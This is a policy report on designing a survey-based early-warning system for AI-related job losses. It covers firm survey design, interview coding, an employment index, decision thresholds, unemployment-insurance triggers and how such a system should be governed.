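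The bureau plans to put those questions only to businesses that report using AI, which would leave out firms that lose work because their customers use it. This restriction can also hide how quickly AI-related hiring cuts are spreading. The New York Fed's *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) reports that 12 per cent of service firms using AI in its region said in August 2025 that they had hired fewer people because of it. A year later the figure was 15 per cent, according to Liberty Street Economics. The share of service firms using AI also rose that year, from 40 to 61 per cent, so the share of all service firms hiring less because of AI nearly doubled, from about 5 to 9 per cent.

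Numbers also let an interviewer check a firm's answers against each other. Tasks that took 150 hours a week amount to about four full-time posts. If a firm lists those tasks but says AI removed 20 posts, the interviewer should call to ask about the difference. Many managers will not know an exact figure, so the form should accept a range.

#### Staffing before AI

The survey mentions AI only after firms have reported their staffing and plans. A manager who has just answered five minutes of questions about AI may remember the one job it affected and forget four others, or may adjust an estimate to suit what the bank seems to want. The Census Bureau also asks about staff and demand before AI, but it tells businesses on its welcome page that the survey covers AI. The proposed invitation would instead describe a survey of staffing and business conditions.

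There is little direct evidence on how much question order affects firms' answers. Demmelhuber and Wohlrabe (2026), in *Question Order and Expectation Formation*, registered an experiment for August 2026 in the business survey of the ifo Institute, a German research organisation. They planned to randomly assign about 4,000 firms to three versions of the questionnaire. One version puts the questions about expectations at the start, another puts them after questions about costs, skilled labour and competition, and the third puts them after neutral questions. The experiment should be able to detect a difference between versions of about 5 percentage points in the share of firms expecting better business. The registration contains no results, and the experiment does not test questions about AI.

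The bank could run its own test by asking half the panel the AI questions first. But with 300 firms in each half, it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more around a 10 per cent share. A larger existing survey, such as the Decision Maker Panel, would suit this test better. After their first round, panel members will also know that the AI questions are coming. The bank can check whether this changes their answers by comparing new members with similar firms that have answered before.

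Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, randomised the order of task ratings in a long survey for a certification programme. Respondents gave lower average ratings to tasks that came later. The study didn't ask for headcounts, but its result is a reason to put the staffing questions first and keep the form short. The Census Bureau's regular questionnaire takes about nine minutes, and the version with extra AI questions takes about 20. The proposed survey should aim for 15 minutes, with the firm's previous headcount already filled in.

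#### Fixed wording

Small differences in a survey can produce very different answers. In late 2025, 18 per cent of US firms used AI on the Census Bureau's measure, or 32 per cent weighted by employment, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Yotzov and colleagues found 78 per cent. TechInformed partly attributes the gap to large employers adopting AI earlier, but weighting the Census figure by employment removes less than a quarter of it. The rest probably comes from who answered and what they were asked. Yotzov and colleagues had executives tick technologies on a list that included robotics, while the bureau asked whether the business had used AI in a two-week period.

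The bank should therefore keep the survey's wording fixed. If it has to change a question, it should give the old version to a random half of the panel and the new one to the other half for at least two quarters, so it can measure the break in the series.

#### How far to trust plans

Yotzov and colleagues found that executives' forecasts of their firms' total employment a year ahead closely matched what happened. Firms' forecasts about AI have been less reliable. In August 2024, about 13 per cent of service firms in the New York Fed's survey expected AI to cause layoffs within six months, but a year later only 1 per cent reported any. In August 2025, 13 per cent again expected layoffs, and 4 per cent reported them in August 2026. These comparisons are rough because each forecast covered the six months after the survey, while the report a year later covered only the six months after that.

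Firms' forecasts may improve with experience. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, Tina Highfill and Jon Samuels compared firms' predictions of AI use with actual use six months later. Adoption was slower than firms expected at first, then briefly faster, and recently close to their forecasts. In late 2025 just over 20 per cent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and TechInformed reports that just over 21 per cent were doing so by the second quarter of 2026. But it is easier for a firm to predict whether it will buy software than which jobs that software will replace.

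The panel would let the bank compare firms' plans with what they later did. If firms planned to leave 500 posts empty because of AI and had left 150 empty a year later, the conversion rate would be 0.3. The bank could then multiply the number of posts in new plans by 0.3 to estimate how many will be left empty. Until it has at least a year of results, it should publish plans separately and treat them as a weak signal.

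### Turning interview notes into data

The bank would telephone about 60 panel members each quarter. Half would be firms that reported an effect of AI, and half would be chosen at random from the rest, to find effects the questionnaire missed. Staff would code the notes from these calls and from the bank's ordinary contact interviews by the same rules. Software like Australia's text tool could find relevant paragraphs, but people should assign the codes.

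Each separate staffing change gets one row with five entries:

- the margin, meaning how the firm adjusted: attrition, a cancelled hire, a postponed hire, a layoff or an added job
- the occupation, using the official classification
- the size, in posts
- whether the change is realised or expected, and by when
- the stated cause, coded as AI alone, AI with another cause, or another cause alone

Suppose an interviewer writes this note about an insurer with 400 employees:

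> Six claims clerks left between July and September. The firm replaced two and will leave four posts empty because AI now reads the claim forms. It had budgeted for ten trainees but hired seven, partly because premium income was weak and partly because AI does some first-year work. It laid no one off and hired a data engineer to run the new software. It expects to leave five more clerical posts empty by next September if the software passes an audit.

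The coded version is:

| Margin | Occupation | Posts | Realised or expected | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attrition | Claims clerks | −4 | Realised | AI alone |
| Cancelled hires | Trainees | −3 | Realised | AI and weak demand |
| Layoffs | All | 0 | Realised | None |
| Added job | Data engineer | +1 | Realised | AI alone |
| Attrition | Clerical staff | −5 | Expected within 12 months, if the audit succeeds | AI alone |

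The rows leave out the two clerks whom the firm replaced, because those posts still exist. They include the zero for layoffs to show that the interviewer asked. The firm has lost a net three posts to AI, or 0.75 per cent of its staff, if AI caused none of the three cancelled hires, and six, or 1.5 per cent, if it caused all three. Coders should keep the firm's exact words about the cause beside each row, because people often tidy up the wording when they summarise interviews.

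Two people should code every note without seeing each other's work. Simple agreement is a misleading check when AI reports are rare. Suppose each coder finds AI-related losses in ten out of 100 notes, but they agree on only six of those. They also agree that 86 notes contain none, so they agree on 92 per cent overall. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

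$P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these coders need clearer rules.

Coders could practise on real answers from Duke University's *CFO Survey AI Dashboard*, which publishes what financial executives wrote about the roles AI replaces or enhances, without identifying their firms. Baslandze and colleagues matched those answers to official occupation groups and found that firms most often described AI as replacing office and administrative work. Half the firms said AI would replace no roles. The answers describe roles and responsibilities, so coders would still need the number of posts before counting "replaced" as a job loss.

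### From firms to a national index

The main index would estimate the percentage of jobs that AI removed or prevented in the past quarter, after subtracting the jobs it added:

$$I = 100 \times \frac{\sum_f r_f \sum_k c_k J_{fk}}{\sum_f r_f N_f}$$

$N_f$ is the number of people firm $f$ employed three months ago. $J_{fk}$ is the number of posts lost in coded change $k$ at that firm, with added jobs counted as negative. The index covers only realised changes, and postponed hires stay out until the firm cancels them. It has three weights:

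- The representation weight, $r_f$, is the number of firms in the country that each respondent stands for. If a group contains 5,000 firms and 25 answer, each has a weight of 200. This corrects for deliberately including so many large firms.
- The cause weight, $c_k$, is 1 if the firm names AI alone, 0.5 if it names AI with another cause, and 0 otherwise. The 0.5 is arbitrary, so the bank should also publish the index with 0 and with 1 in its place.
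- The employment weight comes from counting posts instead of firms. A 1 per cent loss adds 50 posts at a firm with 5,000 employees and one post at a firm with 100.

For the insurer, the cause weights give 4 + 1.5 − 1, or 4.5 posts. The table combines it with two other invented firms.

| Firm | Employees | Firms represented | Posts lost to AI | Employees represented | Lost posts represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
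| Insurer | 400 | 20 | 4.5 | 8,000 | 90 |
| Shop | 20 | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Bank | 5,000 | 2 | 50 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Total | | 1,022 | | 38,000 | 190 |

The index is 190 / 38,000, or 0.5 per cent of jobs. Of the 1,022 firms represented, 22 (about 2 per cent) are affected. The index would be about 0.4 per cent if the trainees were given a cause weight of 0, and about 0.6 per cent with a weight of 1.

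One very large employer could still dominate the result. Baslandze and colleagues limited this by capping the employment figure for the biggest firms in their sample. The proposed index should cap any single firm at 5 per cent of the total weight, and the bank should say when the cap applies. The bank should also calculate a separate index for entry-level posts.

The index would still reflect only what firms attribute to AI, and it would leave out firms founded after the bank drew its sample.

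### Payroll and vacancy data

To measure the target, the bank needs monthly figures on hiring and employment by age and occupation. The government's household survey is too small to provide them, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* notes. Private payroll companies have data this detailed, and *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, by Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, recommends partnerships that would give governments secure, continuing access to it. The bank should use at least two providers, since one payroll company's clients may not be typical.

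Job advertisements arrive sooner and can show a fall in junior openings before it affects payrolls. But they miss posts that firms fill privately, and one advertisement can cover several jobs. Their main use would be to check the survey. If firms report cancelling more trainee posts while advertisements for trainees keep rising, the bank should find out why before it issues a warning.

Linking each panel member's answers to its own payroll, with its consent, would be better still. The bank could then check whether the insurer that reported four empty claims posts employed four fewer clerks, and whether it had filled the posts a year later. The Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Employer Reports in Understanding Labor Markets* notes that researchers can already link Census Bureau surveys to employment records over time. Some observers also want more states to collect occupations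 in employers' unemployment insurance filings, though the filings would still arrive too late to give the first warning.

### AI capability as an earlier signal

AI has to be able to do some of a worker's job before it can replace them, so the bank could also follow tests of what AI can do. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

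A score like this is available when a company releases a model, before most employers have tried it. A firm then has to buy the software, fit it into its work, trust the results and decide that it needs fewer people. Even then, it may not reduce its headcount until someone leaves. The capability score can therefore be available months or years before the first job is lost.

The same steps make the warning uncertain, because a firm can stop at any of them. Suppose a firm has a 60 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps within a year, once it has completed the one before. Its chance of completing all four is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 per cent. A firm that reports an empty post has already completed all four, so its report comes later but is much stronger evidence.

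AI capability has recently grown faster than its reported effect on hiring. The best Remote Labor Index score rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while the share of New York-area service firms hiring less because of AI roughly doubled. At the typical service firm there that used AI, only 17 per cent of workers were using it in August 2026. Employment may respond later, or firms may mostly use the new capability to produce more.

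The score of 41.3 per cent is the share of projects the model completed acceptably, not the share of jobs AI can do. Most employees' work is not a series of separate projects with a clear end. A client who gave the model ten projects could expect about four acceptable results, but would have to check all ten to find them. The score also depends on the model. Anthropic's comparison gave about 21 per cent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and many employers will choose a cheaper model than the one with the highest score.

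For these reasons, the bank should leave capability scores out of the employment index and use them to decide which businesses to contact and what to ask them. If scores rose sharply for design projects, the bank could add design studios and their clients to the next round and ask the agencies about orders for designers. It should also review once a year which occupations count as exposed, since ratings based on older models will leave out tasks that newer ones can do. When it changes the list, it should keep publishing results for the old one so that readers don't mistake a change in the definition for a change in hiring.

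## Thresholds and policy responses

No level on California's dashboard commits the state to act, so officials have to decide how to respond each time claims rise. A government could instead decide in advance how likely displacement must be before it takes each step. The warning levels proposed here and the figures in the worked examples are illustrative. In the examples, displacement means that hiring in the occupations most exposed to AI falls short by at least 5 percentage points over the next 12 months, after the survey's adjustments for sales and for other occupations.

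### The cost of acting and the cost of waiting

Let $p$ be the probability of displacement. A government that acts when no displacement comes wastes $C$, and one that fails to act when it does come loses $L$. On average, acting therefore costs $(1-p)C$ and waiting costs $pL$. Acting is the better choice when $pL$ is larger than $(1-p)C$, which rearranges to:

$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

The government should act once the probability passes 10 per cent if $L$ is nine times $C$, or 50 per cent if the two are equal.

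$L$ is the harm the action would have prevented, minus the cost of the action. Suppose a state can spend $10 million on repairing the software that pays unemployment benefits, which would prevent $100 million of harm from late payments if claims surged. Then $C$ is $10 million, $L$ is $90 million and the threshold is 10 per cent. A retraining programme that costs $400 million and prevents $800 million of lost earnings has a threshold of 50 per cent. If it would prevent only $500 million, the threshold is 80 per cent. If it would prevent less than it costs, it is not justified at any probability.

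So the cheaper a programme is, the weaker the evidence needed to start it should be. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and researchers signed a statement titled "We Must Act Now". One of its organisers, Anton Korinek, said that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late" (Wilson, 2026, *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies*). The cost rule supports him, since it never requires certainty for a programme worth having. But the statement proposes no specific policies, and the amount of evidence required under the rule varies widely from one policy to another.

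Some reforms would be useful even if AI displaced nobody. Better benefit software, for example, also helps in an ordinary recession, so little of the money is wasted and $C$ is small. *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, from the Washington research organisation Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job loss does not excuse inaction. The rule leads to the same conclusion for reforms like this.

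A government can usually wait another quarter for better data, though the rule assumes it has only one chance to act. When waiting is possible, $L$ is only the harm from three months' delay, which raises the threshold for anything expensive and hard to reverse. Preparation makes waiting safer, because a government that has already written the rules for a programme can start it sooner.

### How far a signal should move the estimate

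Suppose a government starts with a 5 per cent probability of displacement. The survey gives a warning in 80 per cent of the years when displacement follows (its sensitivity) and in 15 per cent of the years when it does not (its false positive rate). In 4,000 such years, displacement would follow in 200, and the survey would give a warning in 160 of them. It would also give 570 false alarms in the other 3,800 years. The probability of displacement after a warning is therefore 160 out of 730, or about 22 per cent:

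$$P(D \mid S) = \frac{0.80 \times 0.05}{0.80 \times 0.05 + 0.15 \times 0.95} \approx 0.22$$

Now suppose staffing agencies also report that AI is reducing their clients' orders, and that this second signal has a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 10 per cent. If its errors are independent of the survey's, it would accompany 96 of the 160 correct warnings and 57 of the 570 false alarms. The probability that a warning is correct when both signals appear therefore rises to 96 out of 153, or about 63 per cent.

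The errors may well not be independent, because managers and recruiters read the same headlines. Suppose the agencies agree with 70 per cent of the survey's correct warnings, but with 40 per cent of its false alarms instead of 10 per cent. Then 112 correct warnings and 228 false alarms remain, and the probability that a confirmed warning is correct is only 33 per cent. A payroll count would be a better second signal, since it does not depend on anyone's explanation. Two quarters of the same survey are not independent either, because seven-eighths of the firms appear in both.

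The absence of a warning is also evidence. If the survey gives a warning but the agencies do not, and their errors are independent, the probability falls from 22 to 11 per cent. If the survey gives no warning, the probability falls from its starting value of 5 per cent to about 1 per cent.

Nobody has measured these error rates for job losses from AI, and the result is sensitive to them. With a false positive rate of 30 per cent, a warning from the survey would raise the probability to only 12 per cent. The Beige Book's run of false alarms after 2021 is a reason to take a rate that high seriously. The result depends as much on the starting probability. With the original error rates, a warning would raise a 2 per cent probability to about 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent probability to about 37 per cent. Whoever issues the warnings should publish the result for several starting probabilities,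 so that readers can see how much it varies.

### Four warning levels

| Level | Probability needed | Evidence needed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watch | 10% | A weak signal, such as more planned cuts or fewer orders at staffing agencies | Survey exposed industries every month, interview more firms |
| 2. Prepare | 20% | A rise in completed job losses that exceeds the survey's margin of error | Test and repair benefit systems, draft rules for wage insurance, pilot training schemes |
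| 3. Support | 50% | The survey signal, plus a hiring shortfall in payroll data that less exposed occupations do not share | Start wage insurance and larger training programmes, pay an allowance to people seeking a first job |
| 4. Extend | None | Unemployment above a set trigger, whatever the cause | Lengthen unemployment benefits automatically |

The first three thresholds correspond to losses from inaction of nine, four and one times the cost of acting needlessly. In the worked example, the survey's warning moves the government to level 2. A second, independent signal raises the probability above 50 per cent, but a second signal that partly repeats the first leaves the government at level 2. The government must also meet the evidence requirement, so officials who favour a programme cannot reach level 3 just by assuming a higher starting probability. Agency reports alone would not meet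 this requirement, however high the calculated probability.

Level 4 is independent of the other levels and could take effect in a recession unrelated to AI. It has no probability threshold because unemployment has already happened by the time it applies, and people without work need an income whatever the cause.

The preparation at level 2 addresses a known weakness in unemployment insurance. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) notes that many US states still run the program on old systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic. These states took months to put emergency extensions into effect and made billions of dollars in improper payments. Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in how governments respond to it, but its criticism of the systems rests partly on reports by government auditors.

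Anthropic's framework also has tiers, but they are triggered mainly by the unemployment rate, at about 5 per cent, about 10 per cent and above historical peaks. The unemployment rate is easy to understand and hard for any one firm to manipulate. However, a fall in hiring could do a lot of damage before unemployment rose from 5 to 10 per cent. Anthropic partly allows for this by placing wage insurance and training grants in the lowest tier and asking governments to watch labour force participation, underemployment and pay as well.

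### Triggers based on unemployment

The best-known automatic trigger is the Sahm rule, named after the economist Claudia Sahm. It signals a recession when the three-month average unemployment rate is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. *Recession Ready*, a collection of policy proposals, calls for the US government to respond to the signal with large stimulus cheques, more infrastructure spending and higher food benefits, according to the think tank AEI.

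The United States already has a programme that extends unemployment benefits automatically. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and the Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment passes a legal threshold. But Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber (2022) explain in *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* that the programme rarely starts because its thresholds are so strict. States can also opt out of the less strict thresholds.

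A Senate bill from 2025 would loosen them. It would add 13 weeks if the three-month average rate, in the state or nationally, reached 5.5 per cent, or if the national rate rose by the Sahm rule's half a point. Extra benefits would reach 26 weeks at 6.5 per cent unemployment, 39 at 7.5 per cent and 52 at 8.5 per cent, according to Senator Bennet's office's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025). In October 2026 Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released a broader draft that builds on this bill, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It may face long odds in a Republican-controlled committee, as Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, points out. Another Democratic senator, Brian Schatz,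 was reported in March to be drafting a bill that would start an automatic response across government if unemployment stayed above 5.5 per cent for two quarters, according to Kumaresan (2026), in *AI Tax Coming?*

All these triggers work better for a sudden rise in unemployment than a slow one. Suppose unemployment starts at 4 per cent and rises by 0.03 points every month. Its three-month average is never more than 0.36 points above its low for the previous year, so it never reaches the Sahm rule's 0.5-point threshold. Unemployment reaches 5.1 per cent after three years and takes more than four years to reach the 5.5 per cent trigger. Displacement through attrition could look like this, or might not raise unemployment at all if young people stay in education or stop looking for work.

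The triggers can also act too early. In the summer of 2024 the Sahm rule's measure passed its threshold of half a percentage point, but no recession followed. Chodorow-Reich and colleagues simulated the work histories of individuals in each state and found that triggers designed to respond at the start of a recession extend unemployment benefits when the labour market is healthier than it has usually been during past extensions. In the recessions of 2001 and 2007 to 2009, Congress's one-off extensions added about as many weeks of benefits in total as common proposals for automatic triggers would have, but concentrated them more where jobs were scarcer.

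There is a fair argument for leaving the decision to legislators, but Gruber says that Congress often acts at the last minute, or a week or two after benefits have run out, and that this "kind of uncertainty is costly to people" (MIT Economics' *Economists weigh a new approach to unemployment insurance*). In the simulations, automatic triggers add almost no cost because Congress extends benefits in recessions anyway. They may add more during slow displacement, since Congress might never have voted for an extension without an obvious crisis.

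Longer benefits may also discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites research finding that extensions had little such effect in the 2007 to 2009 recession or the pandemic. In both periods jobs were scarce or unavailable because of illness, so the effect could be larger if only some occupations were shrinking and other employers were short of staff.

On balance, the automatic extension is worth having at level 4, with steps that add more weeks as unemployment rises. It should not be the only response to AI, because it would come too late for some people and exclude others.

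### Who the help would reach

Most unemployment insurance excludes people who are new to the labour market or returning after time away, according to Equitable Growth. This gap is serious because the clearest evidence of harm concerns entry-level hiring. Extending benefits from 26 to 52 weeks would pay nothing to a graduate whom an accounting firm would once have hired as a trainee.

The 2025 Senate bill would pay such people a jobseeker's allowance of $250 a week for 26 weeks, or $6,500 in total. Applicants would have to be looking for work, and either be at least 19 or have finished high school. The October 2026 draft also includes a similar allowance. This type of allowance is one of the few current proposals that match what firms describe, so the table includes it at level 3.

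When people lose a job and take a lower-paid one, wage insurance pays them part of the difference. A scheme that covered half the gap would pay $8,000 a year to someone whose earnings fell from $60,000 to $44,000. According to Anthropic's review, US evidence suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work and pays for itself through lower benefit payments and higher tax revenue, while studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging. It doesn't help graduates who have no previous wage to insure.

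Anthropic reports that traditional government retraining programmes have an uneven record, while shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised incomes significantly. At level 2, a government should therefore find employers that would hire the trainees, and expand only the courses that lead to jobs. If it waited until level 3, it would be more likely to fund whatever courses already existed.

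Programmes specifically for people displaced by AI need rules for who qualifies. The October draft includes Transition Wages, which would give workers displaced by technological change up to 26 more weeks of support while they retrain. Someone would have to judge whether each applicant lost their job because of AI, and employers often do not know. Officials have had to make a similar judgement under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth (2026) describes it as the longest-running targeted policy of this kind.

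The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours general unemployment insurance, because it already exists in every state and can respond to many kinds of shock. This is persuasive for income support, but Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* argues that the system was never meant for large, prolonged disruptions or for retraining. A sensible compromise is to use the survey to choose industries and occupations for extra help, then accept anyone who recently worked or trained in them, without asking whether AI was responsible. Some people would receive help for unrelated job losses, and the government should count that in $C$. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* similarly calls for targeted, adaptive policy, because the effects of AI will be uneven.

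Any of these choices requires a realistic cost estimate. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan estimates the cost of one such proposal. A government could use estimates like his to set its threshold before a warning comes.

### Who should run the system

The central bank should run the survey, because firms already trust it with confidential information, but it should not decide when a programme starts. If its survey results directly triggered funding, politicians and firms would have a reason to pressure it, and that pressure could also damage its work on interest rates.

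A small unit outside the bank should issue the warning. Anthropic recommends a dedicated government unit to track AI's effects and flag early signals. For this system, the unit could have a seven-person panel from the statistics agencies, the labour ministry and universities, serving fixed, staggered terms. The panel would set the probability and the warning level. The legislature would decide beforehand which spending each level releases, and could vote to cancel that spending. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* similarly recommends frequent data collection and rapid-response frameworks that governments develop in advance.

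The panel should publish its decision on a fixed date each quarter, even when nothing has changed. The announcement should include the survey results, the calculation and any dissenting votes. A fixed date prevents a minister from delaying bad news until after an election. It also prevents investors from reading meaning into the timing.

If newspapers report that the government has raised its warning about AI, more managers may name AI as the reason for an unfilled post in the next survey, three months later. The panel should therefore not raise the level again in the quarter after a rise on firms' explanations alone. It should wait for payroll data, which headlines can affect only if employers actually hire fewer people.

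#### Confidentiality

Individual answers should stay inside the central bank, and the law should bar tax authorities, regulators and courts from using them. The bank also has to prevent readers from working out an answer from published totals. If three insurers in one region reported 90 lost posts between them, an insurer that had reported 60 would know that the other two had lost 30. To prevent this, the bank could withhold any figure that covers fewer than ten firms or in which one firm accounts for more than half of the total. With 25 firms in each group, it would often have to combine groups before publishing details about occupations.

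#### Answers meant to influence policy

Once a survey can lead to spending, firms may adjust their answers. Employers that want subsidised training could exaggerate the number of posts they plan to cut, and those that fear new taxes could understate it. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a House bill under which AI companies would pay a tax on their revenue or on tokens, the units of text their models process, to fund jobs if the technology caused mass unemployment. An AI company on the survey panel would then have a reason to report that its products had not replaced any workers.

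A false answer from one firm would barely change the survey's results. Thirty firms in a sample of 600 would have to answer falsely to raise the share of affected firms from 10 to 15 per cent. A trade association might organise that within one industry, so the bank should look for sudden changes in the answers of firms that belong to the same association. It should also compare a random selection of answers with payroll records. Most importantly, no firm's own answer should affect what it pays or receives.

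### Testing the rules on past episodes

The AI questions are new, so researchers cannot test them on past data. But they could test the panel's procedure by searching old Beige Book reports for worries about structural change, including those that faded. They would fix the warning rules in advance, use only the text and statistics available at each date, and add recessions to the episodes covered.

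The cost rule can also be used to score the results. Suppose the record contains four episodes of large job loss. A sensitive rule catches three of them and raises six false alarms, while a strict rule catches two and raises one false alarm.

| | Sensitive rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Missed episodes | 1 | 2 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Total cost if $L = 9C$ | 15C | 19C |
| Total cost if $L = C$ | 7C | 3C |

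The sensitive rule is better for deciding when to prepare, and the strict rule is better for deciding when to start an expensive programme.

Four episodes are too few to establish how reliable either rule is. If a rule catches three of the four, its true sensitivity could plausibly be from about 20 to 99 per cent. The panel should therefore also run the system for at least a year without attaching spending to levels 2 and 3, and publish what it would have done.

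### Lowering a warning

The panel should not lower the warning level after only a brief dip in the probability, because a warning that rises and falls every quarter would be useless for planning. It could lower the level only after the probability has stayed below half that level's threshold for two consecutive quarters. Level 3, for example, would begin at 50 per cent and end after two consecutive quarters below 25 per cent. Gascon and Martorana's recession rule uses the same two thresholds.

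People already receiving help should be able to use their full entitlement even if conditions improve. The 2025 Senate bill would allow this for anyone claiming extended benefits when the state's unemployment rate fell. It would also remove a rule that makes a state wait 13 weeks after ending extended benefits before restarting them, even if its labour market worsens again.

Each level 3 programme should also expire after a year unless the panel confirms that the evidence still supports it. Otherwise, the people and organisations that benefit from a programme will have a strong reason to defend it after the need has passed.

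The panel has to be careful about treating a fall in the main survey index as recovery, because the index measures new losses each quarter and can fall without the lost jobs returning. The employers with 100,000 staff who cut hiring by 10 per cent lose 200 posts in the first month but only about 97 a month after three years, because fewer people remain to leave. The index would halve even though these employers were still hiring 10 per cent fewer people than before.

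For that reason, falling survey readings should be enough to end the extra monitoring at level 1, but not the support at level 3. The panel should keep that support until hiring in the affected occupations recovers, or until the people who would have entered them are finding comparable work elsewhere. If neither has happened after two or three years, the change is probably lasting. The legislature should then decide whether to replace the temporary programmes with permanent ones, since workers and training providers can't plan around programmes that are renewed every year.
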